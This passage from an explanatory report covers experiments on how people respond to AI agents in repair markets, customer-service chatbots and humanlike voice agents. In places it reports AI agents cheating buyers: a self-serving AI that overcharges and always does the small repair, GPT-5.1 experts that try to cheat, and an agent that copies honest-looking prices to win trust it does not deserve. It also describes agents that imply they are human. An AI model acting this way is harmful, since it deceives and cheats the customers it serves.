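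In another experiment, human experts could delegate their decisions to the AI and choose its objective, and most did. The most popular objectives were to maximise the expert's payoff or the joint payoff of expert and buyer. Some buyers could see which objective an expert had chosen, while others saw only the prices and whether the expert was using the AI. The table compares the two objectives in markets with no rule against cheating. It assumes that the AI with the joint objective does the right repair and charges for it, as it generally did in simulations.

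| | AI that maximises the expert's payoff | AI that maximises the joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a small or big repair | 3 or 5 | 4 or 8 |
| Buyer's result with a small problem | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Buyer's result with a big problem | 0 − 5 = −5 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Buyer's average result | 0 | 4 |
| Share of buyers' choices, objective hidden | 53% | 20% |
| Share of buyers' choices, objective visible | 11% | 58% |

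Buyers who couldn't see the AI's objective mostly chose the selfish AI, presumably because it looked cheaper. When they could see it, most chose the AI that served both sides. The share of buyers who approached any expert rose from 66% to 80%, and the market's income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum possible. Human experts who made their own decisions also lost customers. They may have been as honest as the AI that served both sides, but they couldn't prove it.

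A real firm would find it harder to convince buyers. In the experiment the published objective controlled the AI, but a garage could publish one objective and run its agent on another. The experts also chose an objective without knowing that buyers might see it. If they had known, more of them might have picked an attractive one, but that would help buyers only if the agent followed it, which somebody independent would have to check.

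A buyer can also misunderstand an honest objective. Overcharging moves money from buyer to expert without changing their joint payoff, so the objective of maximising that payoff does not discourage it. In Erlei's simulations of markets where experts had to fix the problem, an AI with this objective overcharged 92% of the time.

Newer models still need a good objective. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated similar markets with GPT-5.1 agents as both experts and buyers. Experts without a stated objective still tried to cheat. Instructions to care about equal outcomes or the joint payoff almost stopped the cheating in one-off dealings. Over 16 rounds, however, experts that cared about equal outcomes did many more unnecessary big repairs. A published objective is therefore most useful alongside a record of what the agent has done.

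### Avoiding a second queue

Some customers avoid a chatbot because they may have to queue for a human afterwards. For *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway surveyed 400 people about a recent contact with customer service. Chatbots solved 34 to 42% of their users' requests, depending on the survey round, while human agents solved 79 to 87%. But most people reached a chatbot within a minute and waited longer for a human.

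The researchers recreated this choice in an experiment. One option was to queue for a human, who always solved the problem. The other was to start at once with a chatbot, which might fail and send the participant to a queue for a human. Participants had to sit through three of their choices before they were free to leave, so a bad choice cost them time. The average time for the chatbot option is

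time with chatbot + chance of failure × (queue + time with human).

Suppose that trying a chatbot takes 20 seconds, going to a human takes 40, and users go to the human if the chatbot fails. If the chatbot fails half the time, starting with it takes 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 seconds on average, the same as going straight to the human. If it fails a quarter of the time, starting with it takes 30 seconds on average. Participants used the chatbot more when it performed better, but many still avoided it when it would have saved them time on average.

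People also avoided the two-stage option when nothing on the screen identified it as a chatbot, which means much of their reluctance had nothing to do with AI. Kagan and colleagues found that people were reluctant because they disliked not knowing how long they would wait, and because they disliked moving from one stage to another even when they knew exactly how long it would take. The chatbot label made them more reluctant only when the waits were longer.

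When the human and the chatbot offered the same service, the label made no detectable difference to which one people chose. In one test 56 of 113 people chose the human, and in another 49 of 100 did. Samples of this size could miss a mild preference, since the margin of error is about nine or ten percentage points. The "human" was also only simulated on screen. When a research assistant played the human in a live chat, people used the chatbot somewhat less. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the published version of the study, likewise concludes that more realistic differences between human and chatbot reduce chatbot use.

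Two cheap changes made participants more likely to use the chatbot. Telling them the average total time for each option worked whether the waits were short or long. Having the chatbot say when it couldn't solve a problem, instead of always offering an answer, helped only when the waits were short. Kagan and colleagues estimate that such changes could save a moderately busy service up to 19.7% of its staffing costs.

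Firms can also shorten the second queue, which made people more willing to try the chatbot. Say that customers wait ten minutes for a five-minute call with a human, and that a chatbot takes three minutes and solves 40% of problems. Trying the chatbot first takes

3 + 0.6 × 15 = 12 minutes

on average, compared with 15 for going straight to a human. But a customer whose problem it can't solve spends 18 minutes. If the firm holds her place in the queue while she talks to the chatbot, she has only seven minutes left to wait when it fails, and the average falls to

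3 + 0.6 × 12 = 10.2 minutes.

Even in the worst case she spends 15 minutes, so she loses no time by trying the chatbot. A firm that mistook her caution for a dislike of AI might pay for a more charming chatbot without changing the queue.

### Humanlike voices, names and manners

Designers have often tried to reduce the penalty by making machines seem more human. According to Wang and colleagues' review of earlier work, humanlike faces and displays of emotion did little to increase cooperation, and very humanlike machines can strike people as eerie. Some studies had more success with feminine features such as long hair, but the researchers consider this approach ethically questionable.

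Humanlike speech worked better in the freight calls, where it roughly halved the drop in responses caused by telling drivers they were talking to an AI. Drivers may have found an AI with natural speech easier to talk to, or they may have missed, forgotten or disbelieved the disclosure because everything they heard afterwards sounded like a person. Whether the design is acceptable depends heavily on which explanation is right.

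An agent can disclose that it is an AI in a few seconds, but the customer hears its voice and manner for the whole call. An agent might say it is an AI, then introduce itself as Emma, hesitate, sigh and mention that it has had a busy morning. A customer who missed the disclosure has every reason to think that Emma is a person, and even one who heard it may stop thinking about it. Researchers could find out how often this happens by asking people after the call whether they had spoken to a human. If, among calls that included a disclosure, more people say yes after humanlike calls than after plain ones, the humanlike design has made the disclosure less effective.

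Humanlike design has honest uses. Natural rhythm makes speech easier to follow, and an agent that waits for someone to finish a sentence is more useful than one that interrupts. An agent can also be courteous without claiming to be human. A reasonable test is whether a feature would still help a customer who always remembered that she was talking to an AI. Clear speech passes this test, but an agent's claim to have had a busy morning fails because it does nothing for her unless she believes it. Hesitations are harder to judge because a short "um" can show that the agent is still working on an answer, or it can serve only to make the agent sound human.

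A human name can lead customers to apply their prejudices about people to an agent. In the travel-agency experiment, customers bought half as much from an agent with a woman's name. A firm that compared names for its AI agent might therefore learn to use male names for selling and female names for calming angry customers. This could be profitable, but it would build customers' stereotypes into the product. A name that isn't used for people avoids this problem and reminds customers that they are talking to an AI.

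Humanlike features also can't remove a well-founded complaint against the firm. Kagan and colleagues describe experiments by Castelo and others in which customers disliked service bots because they thought firms used them to cut costs at customers' expense. A lower price would give these customers some of the savings, which a warmer voice can't do. Anwar and Georgalos likewise argue that cooperation in their games came from the chance to agree on a rule and an AI that kept to it. They didn't test emotional language or humanlike cues, so their results show only that people could cooperate at a high rate without them.

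### Exploited agents and undeserved trust

People may exploit an agent that accepts losses to win their approval. *Algorithm exploitation*, a 2021 paper by Karpus and colleagues, found that people feel less guilty about taking advantage of an AI. Making an agent kinder would raise people's expectations of it without giving them more reason to feel guilty. In the no-chat games against GPT-5.2, the human defected first in 99.6% of the cases where cooperation broke down, which fits this pattern.

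Wang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers at junctions are less willing to give way to driverless cars than to other drivers. A driver who expects a driverless car to stop can push in front of it with less fear of a collision. The car's cautious design then delays its passengers.

Exploitation may vary by country, since the later study by Karpus and colleagues (2025) found no penalty in Japan. A generous agent that does well in tests in Tokyo could therefore be exploited more in Chicago. The Chinese students' treatment of cooperative agents suggests that the Japanese result may not hold across East Asia.

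A hotel's agent might refund £50 to anyone who complains. If only the 30 guests in every thousand with a genuine complaint ask, the refunds cost £1,500. If another 50 hear that the agent refunds everyone and ask too, the cost rises to £4,000. The hotel could allow each guest one refund without questions and have a person check later claims. Honest guests would hardly notice, but anyone trying to exploit the agent repeatedly would have to deal with staff.

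People can also trust an agent more than it deserves, and firms can profit from this. In some of Erlei's markets, experts could use only an AI that maximised their own payoff. With no rule against cheating, 56% of buyers approached an expert when they could see the AI's objective and 70% when they couldn't. Hiding the objective raised experts' average earnings from 1.1 to 1.9 points and cut buyers' from 2.1 to 1.2, less than the 1.6 points they would have received by staying out of the market.

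An agent can win undeserved trust by copying honest people. In other markets, buyers could see which repair they got, and experts could charge only for that repair. Erlei gave one version of the selfish AI 300 examples of human buyers' choices and the prices they had seen. It then charged 4 points for a small repair and 8 for a big one. Such prices suggest honesty, because the expert makes a profit of 2 points either way and gains nothing by choosing the wrong repair. About as many buyers approached this AI (67%) as approached human experts (66%), but it always did the small repair. Buyers with small problems gained 6 points and those with big problems lost 4, for an average gain of only 1 point.

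A firm that judged its designs by customer acceptance would have chosen both the hidden objective and the copied prices. Sales figures can't show whether an agent has overcome an unfair bias or talked people out of a sensible suspicion. An auditor would also have to check whether the customers who trusted the agent got the repair they needed.
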